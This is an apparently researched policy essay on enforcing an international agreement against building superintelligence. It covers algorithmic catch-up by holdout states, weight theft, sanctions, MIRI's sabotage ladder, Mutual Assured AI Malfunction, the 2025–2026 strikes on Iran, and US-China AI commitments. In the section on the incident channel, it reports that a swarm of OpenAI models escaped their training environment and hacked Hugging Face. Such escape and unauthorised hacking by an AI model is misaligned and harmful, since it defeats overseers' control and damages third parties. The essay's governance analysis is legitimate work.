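Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put *g* at about 6. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, each trained by a single recipe, to see how much capability extra compute buys. They credited the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data. Scher and colleagues use an older figure of 3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. The years needed to catch up are then:

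| Compute needed falls by | Holdout has 1/10 | Holdout has 1/100 | Holdout has 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 times a year | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times a year | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

These times are for reaching a fixed target, such as the best model in existence when the agreement starts. MIRI's team says a rogue state with little compute would need "many years" of research to cancel the coalition's advantage. Scher and colleagues' own figure implies a little over four years for a state with a hundredth of the compute. That is long compared with recent AI progress but short for an agreement that may have to last decades.

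MIRI's team can reply that an isolated country would improve more slowly than the world has. The historical rates reflect the work of many companies and universities, which used enormous amounts of compute for experiments and learned from one another's papers. A holdout under a research ban would have a small fraction of the people and chips, and much less to copy. This reply is reasonable, but it makes "many years" depend on the ban working.

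The sixfold figure is also very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got central estimates of 4, 5 and 20 from the three generations of Llama, and their full range was 1 to 50. A holdout with a hundredth of the compute would never catch up at a factor of 1, but would do so in 14 months at a factor of 50.

They also assumed that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing improvements from small language models one at a time. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as training runs grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's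 language models. In their experiments, the transformer was about 8 times more efficient than the older design at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a better one.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a sharper contrast. Of a 6,930-fold gain over the same years, it attributes a factor of 2,700 to changes that depend on scale and only about 2.6 to everything else. A developer with a hundredth of the compute would need around 50 years to make up for the shortfall if its gains came only from changes that don't depend on scale.

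That is reassuring about hobbyists, but less so about states. The models in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. A holdout with a hundredth of a frontier developer's compute could still train models far larger than those in the experiments, so it would get much of the benefit of scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason for caution, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their employers kept making the runs larger. Under a lasting shortage of compute, they might look for methods that suit small runs instead, and a holdout would have a strong incentive to do so.

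### What a research ban would have to achieve

To make a hundredfold advantage last 20 years, the coalition would have to limit the holdout's efficiency gains to 26% a year. For ten years, the limit is 58%. The lowest historical rate in the table is 100% a year, and Scher and colleagues' rate is 200%. The ban can allow some progress, but it has to slow the holdout's gains to a small part of the usual pace, whether they come from its own discoveries, published research or hiring someone who knows the methods.

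Steady algorithmic progress would be easier to handle, since the coalition could anticipate the danger and lower its limits. But a single discovery can match years of steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery in a holdout's laboratory would immediately shrink a hundredfold gap to about fourteenfold, perhaps without anyone outside knowing.

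The ban would only gain time. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models competition between developers with more and less compute, finds that those with less still catch up in the long run unless shared progress in algorithms stops altogether. Companies that keep their methods secret only delay the catch-up.

Secrecy would be hard to restore. Governments have restricted nuclear research for decades, but much of AI research has been public, and its main tools are ordinary computers and code. Interviews and whistleblowers might work well in the United States, where researchers change jobs and talk, but they would work badly in a country where talking to a foreign inspector could mean prison. The ban seems more promising as a way to stop members from contributing to an outsider's programme than as a way to stop research inside the outsider's borders.

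### How little compute recent models took

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published figures that make the calculation more pressing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, gives data on how its models had improved. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some took considerably less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

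A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train is only a hundred times above the level at which MIRI's draft bans training. If training efficiency kept improving at historical rates, a run just under the ban could match such a model in 2.6 to 6.6 years. If efficiency tripled every year, then after 5.7 years a year-long run on 16 H100s could also match it, and nobody would have to register those chips.

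The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. The figures applied only to "most" of the Claude models, so the strongest may have taken more compute, and Nesov guessed that one of them had taken about three times as much.

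Nesov is right that the figures don't show where the danger begins. The figures also reflect what Anthropic can do with secret methods, after many experiments that aren't counted in the final run. McCandlish himself said that compute is still an important basis for AI research. A holdout with 32,000 H100s and only published methods would probably build a less capable model. Still, the figures weaken the assumption that frontier training must be too big to hide. They also give a holdout more reason to steal Anthropic's methods, which could save it more compute than it could smuggle.

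Anthropic now recommends that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. That is still ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training, though Anthropic wants oversight rather than a ban. McCandlish expects AI to take over more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs do not grow. A holdout with a good enough AI model could then make up for some of the researchers it lacks.

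### Copied models and groups without a state

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Anyone, including a state or group outside the agreement, can download them for free and benefit from that training without repeating it.

A state or group outside the agreement can also build on existing models. A model usually learns to predict text first, then learns to solve problems in a second stage of training. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text, Radar Digital reports, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. Much of a model's ability can therefore come from later training, which someone else can do to a copy. The earlier MIRI draft limits further training for this reason, but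 16 H100s outside any registered facility could reach its limit of 10²³ operations in about six months.

Theft would give a holdout a better model than anything openly available. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues, described 38 kinds of attack that thieves could use to steal a model's trained files. A stolen model saves the thief the whole cost of training but doesn't give them the ability to make the next one. MIRI's team adds that an outsider with few chips could not run advanced models at a competitive cost. That would matter much less to someone who needed the model for a single attack than to a company selling AI services.

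Groups without a state are the least able to build a frontier model. A cluster of 32,000 H100s would draw 40 to 50 megawatts, about as much as a small city, and a terrorist group could hardly run one without a government's protection. But such groups are well placed to use models that others have released, and threats of retaliation work less well against people with no territory to lose. Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons suggests that lack of knowledge has been an important obstacle to biological attacks. A capable model that would answer any question might reduce that obstacle, though it could not provide practice in a laboratory.

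Chip controls do little about this danger, since the group needs so few chips. The agreement would have to stop members from releasing dangerous models and make them secure the ones they keep. The weakest point could easily be inside the agreement, for instance a company with poor security in a country that obeys every limit on training.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI also worry about a small group having superintelligence, though they see this as a more distant risk. If algorithms kept improving, consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. The team doubts that anyone could monitor those computers and thinks it would be wrong to try.

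### Four months' notice

If an outsider catches up, members need to decide whether to stay in the agreement. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement to limit training compute. With his four-month notice period, they could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that has the chips but has not yet built the data centre.

The agreement would include a right to withdraw and would run for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which it would be safe to relax the limit. If members could not agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

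Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause, and recommends one only because he assumes an outsider has a realistic chance of catching up. Even without a clause, members might claim a right to leave, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal, under strict conditions, after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. He thinks an outsider's rise could count as such a change.

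Four months may be more cautious than the scenario requires. After finishing its data centre, the outsider would still have to train its model, which could take another few months, while members could switch their existing data centres to training on the day they left the agreement. However, members would get an obvious warning in Finke's scenario because a data centre is hard to hide, and they might get none if an outsider caught up through a better algorithm or a stolen model.

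Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, a state that withdrew would have 12 months to help put its large clusters and other dangerous AI assets out of use, and the remaining members could still act against it if it then raced for superintelligence. That removes most of the reason to leave, but it requires a state to give up its best hardware just when it has decided that it can no longer rely on the agreement. Finke assumes that members can't prevent or predict an outsider's purchase of chips, whereas MIRI assumes that they mostly can. Members have little need of a quick exit if MIRI is right, but few governments would accept a year of disarmament if a rival outside the agreement could get chips and was using them to build advanced AI.

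## Rewards, sanctions and sabotage as ways to deal with states that refuse

Chip controls slow an outsider down but don't persuade it to join, so a coalition also needs a way to bring refusing states in or to stop them. The easiest way is to make membership worth more than staying out. The treaty on the ozone layer did this so well that every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

### Treaties that make joining pay

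There is no world government to force states to sign a treaty or stay in it, so Barrett asked which treaties are self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that such treaties tend either to have few members or to achieve little.

A simple example shows why. Suppose each of 100 identical countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 3 to every country, including the one that makes it. If all of them cut, each ends up 290 better off. Members of a treaty cut only if doing so benefits them as a group, which takes at least four members (4 × 3 = 12, against a cost of 10). A treaty of four is stable because if one left, the other three would stop cutting and the leaver would lose its gain of 2. A treaty of five is unstable because each member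 gains 5, but a country that left would gain 12, since the other four would keep cutting. So only four countries cut, and the other 96 don't. If each cut were worth only 0.105 to every country, a stable treaty would have 96 members, but even full cooperation would leave each country just 0.5 better off.

Barrett later showed that a ban on trade with outsiders can change this result. Suppose members trade only with members, outsiders trade only with outsiders, and each trading partner is worth 0.2. A country that joins still loses 7 on its cut, which costs 10 and brings it 3. But once 68 of the other 99 countries have joined, joining gives it 68 trading partners instead of 31. The 37 extra partners are worth 7.4, so it joins, and so does every country after it. When there are few members, no country wants to join. The trade ban has turned the problem into a stag hunt, and the treaty has to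 reach a critical size before it takes effect.

The Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987, limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The treaty would take effect only once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Members then stopped buying CFCs from outsiders, and later stopped selling to them. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, a fund that paid the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India, which had refused to join without such help, joined in 1991 and 1992 respectively.

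### A violation that showed up in the air

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in Nature that global emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so somebody was making it illegally. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to their earlier level.

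Scientists therefore needed more than five years to expose the violation, but the treaty survived and the violation largely stopped. This supports Chayes and Chayes's view that many violations come from weak control rather than a decision to cheat. The offenders seem to have been companies saving money on foam. Beijing had little reason to protect them, but it would have much more reason to protect its own secret AI project.

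The economics of protecting the ozone layer were also unusually favorable. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. It estimated a benefit of about $1.4 trillion even if the United States cut its CFCs alone. A country in that position does best to cut its CFCs whatever others do, so it is in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes that kept refrigerators working.

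Advanced AI has no such substitute, because the capability that makes it dangerous also makes it valuable. A state that gave it up alone would fear falling behind. A secret training run also doesn't release a gas that scientists abroad can measure. A few factories making CFC-11 for five years only slightly delayed the recovery of the ozone layer, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might cause destruction from which no recovery is possible.

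Still, part of the design would carry over. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes offering members access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-member countries, so that companies there could not undercut firms that bear the cost of following the rules. This is probably a good deal for most countries, because they were never going to build superintelligence and would get AI services and chips that they could not otherwise buy. It is a bad deal for a government that wants a military lead, or one that cares more about its own survival than about trade.

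### How often sanctions work

The best-known figures come from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg, whose third edition appeared in 2007. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target gave way, and from 1 to 4 for how much sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two. A product of 9 or more counted as a success:

| Goal of the sanctions | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
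|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime or democratisation | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Ending a military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

Robert Pape disputed the count in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). An earlier edition had listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and Pape accepted only five of them. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, that the target had never given way in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were unclear. His count would cut the success rate from 35% to about 4%. Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions work on their own, when governments nearly always combine them with other pressure. Both questions are defensible, but a coalition dealing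 with a holdout would care more about whether sanctions work in combination, since it would also be withholding chips and might be threatening force.

Both counts may miss the cases where sanctions work best. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that a target that expects to give in will usually do so when threatened, so governments end up imposing sanctions mostly on stubborn targets. Nicholas Miller found the same pattern in nuclear policy in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). After the United States made its threats credible in the late 1970s, countries that depended on it rarely started new weapons programmes. The countries that still tried had little to lose, and sanctions on them usually failed.

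Miller's finding implies that sanctions can work against a country like South Korea but are less likely to work against North Korea, which has found other ways to earn money. For AI, it suggests that a coalition containing both the United States and China could deter far more states than either could alone, because hardly any country could manage if it lost trade with both. Russia has withstood Western sanctions since 2022 largely because China kept trading with it.

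An agreement on superintelligence needs every capable holdout to stop. That would be a major change of policy, which sanctions achieve less than a third of the time, and they often take years to work. Sanctions make more sense for keeping the number of holdouts small than for stopping a project that is a year from finishing.

### The ladder in MIRI's draft

MIRI's proposals therefore go further than sanctions. The annotated draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It allows "protective actions" against any state or group, whether or not it has joined the treaty, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips, or use military force to disable the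 hardware. In an emergency, they could skip the earlier steps.

The draft allows such action only as a last resort, and it must be necessary, proportionate and aimed only at stopping the AI project. The attacker must publish which activities it is targeting and what would make it end the attack, and may not use the threat as an excuse to seize territory or overthrow a government. A 15-member council would review each action afterwards. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on it but no vetoes, so none of them could end its work with a veto, as Russia did with the UN panel on North Korea.

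The scheme is more aggressive than it first appears. A member can attack on its own judgement, since the council reviews an attack only afterwards. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, and those limits are so low that a fairly ordinary model by today's standards could exceed them.

Members would also promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression and not to retaliate. The most likely target, a country that never signed, would have made no such promise. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and international lawyers disagree strongly about how far it covers threats that are still developing. A non-member would call the attack an act of war, and many governments would agree.

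The MIRI team expects the ladder of rewards, sanctions and sabotage to make racing outside the agreement "a visible, difficult, losing bet". It also concedes that members who doubted they could stop a project might leave and race. So coalition members, as well as the holdout, have to believe the ladder would work.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that sabotage could restrain the great powers even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

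Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if the United States tried to build superintelligence, China would be in danger either from the superintelligence, if the United States lost control of it, or from the United States, if it kept control. China would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese project. Once both know this, neither has much reason to start. The researchers believe that this already describes the situation, whether or not governments have noticed.

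A state could start by spying on the phones and messages of a rival state's AI developers, then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the victim might not realise it was under attack. The attacker could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

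For this to deter anyone, each side has to be able to do three different things:

- **See** what the other is building, well enough to tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on spying, backed by inspections that each side demands under threat of sabotage. They suggest that AI inspectors could one day read a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules.
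- **Threaten** damage that would really stop the project. Data centres therefore have to stay vulnerable. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues want the two countries to agree not to try, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences.
- **Survive** the exchange. An attack on a data centre must not turn into a general war, so they want data centres built far from cities and both sides to know the steps of escalation in advance. Each state's nuclear deterrent also has to outlast the other's progress in AI, or it could be helpless by the time it decided to act.

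The comparison with MAD is weakest on timing. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack that everybody would notice. MAIM threatens an attack in response to research, before any harm has happened. Suppose state B thinks there is a chance *p* that A's project will end in disaster or domination, a chance *s* that sabotage would stop it, and a chance *w* that sabotage would start an equally terrible war. Attacking makes sense only if *p* × *s* is greater than *w*. If *w* is 15%, the choice changes over time like this:

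| Stage of A's project | *p* | *s* | *p* × *s* | Should B attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 80% | 8% | No |
| Middle | 40% | 50% | 20% | Yes |
| Late | 60% | 20% | 12% | No |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Early on, the danger is too uncertain to justify risking a war. Later, sabotage may no longer work because copies of the model are in too many places or the AI has helped its owners fix their security. There may be a period in between when the threat is credible, but B has to recognise that period with poor information. If A thinks it can get through the period unnoticed, or that B will hesitate, the threat doesn't deter A.

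Most of the published criticism concerns some part of this calculation. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in 2025 that states can't observe each other's progress well enough. They would watch chips and data centres, and so could miss an advance in algorithms or attack a harmless project. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, also questioned whether sabotage would cause more than a delay and when a state would decide to act. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND thought a doctrine of preventive attack could make a crisis less stable. David Abecassis of MIRI was more sympathetic, but wanted the forbidden line drawn much earlier in development, when crossing it would be easier to see and states would still have time to respond.

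In their reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence has never required certainty, since a state may hold back from an enormous investment that a rival only might destroy. They also specified that the activity to deter is AI research that runs without people. The original paper calls this an intelligence recursion and estimates that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year.

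The first reply is partly right. A 50% chance of losing a project that cost hundreds of billions would worry any finance ministry, but it would worry a government much less if that government thought it was about to lose the race anyway, which is when deterrence matters most. It is also hard to tell from outside when a company has crossed the line, because companies hand research over to AI gradually, and a laboratory where AI does most of the work looks much like one where it does all of it. Anthropic's recent figures on how little compute its models needed also support Arnold's case, because smaller training runs leave fewer signs.

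Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between inspection and security could remain under MAIM, even though MAIM depends on states leaving their AI projects open to attack. The same data centres will probably run hospitals, banks and parts of the armed forces. A government might accept that a rival could wreck its superintelligence project and still refuse inspections that would expose these other systems.

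### Iran since June 2025

Nobody has yet bombed a data centre to stop a training run. The closest comparable case is the series of attacks on Iran, an NPT member. The MIRI team cites Iran as a precedent, saying that other countries repeatedly sabotaged its programme because it was trying to build nuclear weapons. The sabotage does have a long history. The computer worm Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. But it is much less clear whether Iran was trying to build a bomb in 2025.

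Diplomacy had worked better for a while. Under a 2015 deal, Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and accepted far more extensive inspections than usual (Bunn, 2026, *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*). The United States left the deal in 2018 while Iran was complying with it. Iran then sped up enrichment, and in 2021 it stopped letting inspectors into the workshops that made its centrifuges.

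By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons. That was enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within days, though building the bomb would have taken months. But the IAEA could still visit every declared site, so it would probably have noticed. The agency had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme, and American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

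On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in nearly two decades (Alvira, 2026, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*). The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet on 15 June.

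Over 12 days, Israel and then the United States destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be working. The United States dropped 12 of its heaviest conventional bombs on the buried plant at Fordow. The strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to a count by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists.

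The uranium was harder to reach because Iran kept some of it in tunnels at Isfahan that were too deep even for those bombs, so the Americans aimed at the entrances, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Iran stored the material in small canisters and may have moved some before the strikes. Nobody knew how many spare centrifuges it had. President Trump said the programme was "obliterated", but the Defense Intelligence Agency first estimated a delay of a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years.

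Iran responded with a law that barred cooperation with the IAEA until it received security guarantees. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones. On 27 February 2026 the agency reported that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching. A second, longer war began the next day, and more nuclear sites came under attack. In May the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the strikes had badly damaged Iran's ability to turn uranium into a weapon (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, had also said in March that the attacks had rolled the programme back considerably, but told CBS News that "a lot has survived".

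In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to resume (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). They have not resumed at the bombed sites. That same month Iran was reportedly collapsing its own tunnels and mining the approaches to its uranium, as Crissy (2026), in *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans*, relates from American intelligence sources. The change since the first attack looks like this:

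| | Before the bombing, June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | Three known to be working | All three destroyed or badly damaged; the new one at Isfahan not located |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 440.9 kg, by the IAEA's estimate | Unaccounted for |
| Where inspectors could go | Every declared nuclear site | In the latest quarter, only the Bushehr power plant |

The November figures come from Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA answers that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran is still legally bound to let inspectors in, but they did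 have access until the bombing.

The war is unresolved too. On 4 December Iran called its seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz non-negotiable. Andrews and Shawkat (2026) report in *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* that the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports and had turned back or diverted at least 163 ships, and that Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

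Supporters of the attacks can fairly say that Iran has no known bomb and far less equipment to make one. Nobody can show whether it would have built one otherwise. The attacks also left the world knowing less about Iran's nuclear program. Before June 2025, Iran was days away from a bomb's worth of uranium, but the world would have had warning. Now the known plants are in ruins, and if Iran has a few good centrifuges and some of those uranium canisters in a tunnel, there may be no warning.

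In an older example, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein from a hesitant nuclear programme into a determined secret one. Iran may or may not react the same way. But any government can see that Iran was attacked twice when it had no bomb, while North Korea, which has dozens, has not been attacked.

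Force might work better against AI than against a nuclear programme in one respect, because destroyed equipment would be harder to replace. Iran can make new centrifuges, but almost no country could replace a stock of advanced chips if the coalition controlled the factories. However, a copied model is even easier to move than canisters of uranium, so bombing a data centre could stop a training run but would do little about a model that had already been copied elsewhere.

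### When the holdout can hit back

Iran was a fairly weak target, with no nuclear weapons and few allies willing to fight for it, yet it still disrupted one of the world's main oil routes. A nuclear-armed holdout could do far more damage. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. No country has ever launched a major attack on the nuclear weapons programme of a state that already had the bomb.

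If the United States and China both joined an AI agreement, they could put economic pressure on most of the other seven nuclear-armed states, and North Korea has too few chips to be an urgent problem. Russia or India would be harder to deal with. The coalition could deny them chips, stop trading with them and try to sabotage their training runs, but an open strike would risk nuclear war over a danger the target might not believe in. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that risk, but a government that put the danger at 5% probably would not, and the holdout would know that.

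If the violator were the United States or China, only the other could do much about it. A treaty would not change that, but it could make the confrontation less dangerous. It would define the forbidden activities in advance, whereas MAIM leaves states to guess them, and inspections would make a mistaken attack less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss treaties not backed by the threat of force as toothless, but their own plan needs agreed limits, inspections and a promise not to bury data centres, which in practice make up a good part of a treaty.

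Coercion is most likely to cause a war when the target thinks it will be attacked whatever it does. As Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a threat to punish someone for taking another step works only if it comes with a believable promise not to punish them for stopping. Iran had enriched far more uranium than it could plausibly explain, but it was also negotiating, and inspectors were due at its new plant on the day the bombing started. A government that concludes that stopping won't keep it safe has a strong reason to hurry and to hide what it is doing.

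The danger also grows when time seems to be running out. A state that expects its rival to be invulnerable in six months may attack now, even if it would much prefer a deal, because nothing would hold the rival to its promises once it had won. Slowing development would give both sides more time to negotiate, making the threat of force less dangerous and less necessary. Without a slowdown, the two governments could have to decide whether to bomb each other's data centres based on a few intercepted messages about a training run.

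## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

Washington and Beijing have made several promises about AI since 2024, but none limits what either country may build. They have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, to hold talks, and to warn each other about serious accidents. These modest promises are the best evidence so far of what the two leading AI powers will accept from each other.

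### Four steps in two years

| Meeting | What they agreed | In writing? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in each government's summary | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To restart official talks on AI | Reported as an understanding between the presidents | Yes, the talks took place in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Yes, in separate statements | They can see the talks but not the alerts |
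| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People will take part in military decisions that use AI | Announced by an American official; missing from China's summary | No |

Xi Jinping made the nuclear promise with President Biden in 2024. Formal AI talks between officials earlier that year had failed, partly because the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters and the Chinese wanted a broader conversation, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Official talks then lapsed until Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing to revive them.

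American officials hoped to set up a working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate. Instead, they got time during trade talks in New York in September, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system. Chip export controls were not up for negotiation (Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

Trump and Xi accepted the idea in Washington that week. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has three sentences on AI. The American text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's new name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed on that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text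 uses "AI" throughout.

The latest promise is the least certain. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions.

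Bessent also described the promise in two ways, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations. A drone that picks its own targets after an officer launches it might break the first version but not the second. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

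### Why these steps came first

Neither government wants a computer to start a nuclear war, so they gave up almost nothing by making the Lima promise. The United States had already made the same commitment in 2022, together with Britain and France. Downs and his colleagues would call the Lima promise a shallow agreement.

It also doesn't depend on inspection, which would be nearly impossible. Inspectors would have to enter each country's most secret command posts, and even then they could not easily tell whether an officer was making a decision or approving a machine's advice in five seconds.

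The incident channel requires more of governments, because one that reports an accident admits a mistake and may reveal what its models can do. In return, the report may stop a rival from mistaking the accident for an attack. That danger became more concrete in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's models escaped from their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. If they had hacked a Chinese power company instead, Beijing could reasonably have suspected the American government.

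Whether an alert would calm Beijing depends on how often Washington would lie. Suppose Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, and Washington always sends an alert after an accident. If Washington would also send a false alert after 80% of attacks, an alert should lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50% to 44%. If Washington would lie after 20% of attacks, the estimate should fall to 17%. An alert would be more convincing if it arrived before Beijing noticed the break-in, or came with records that Chinese engineers could check.

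EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments have so far not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents count, or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

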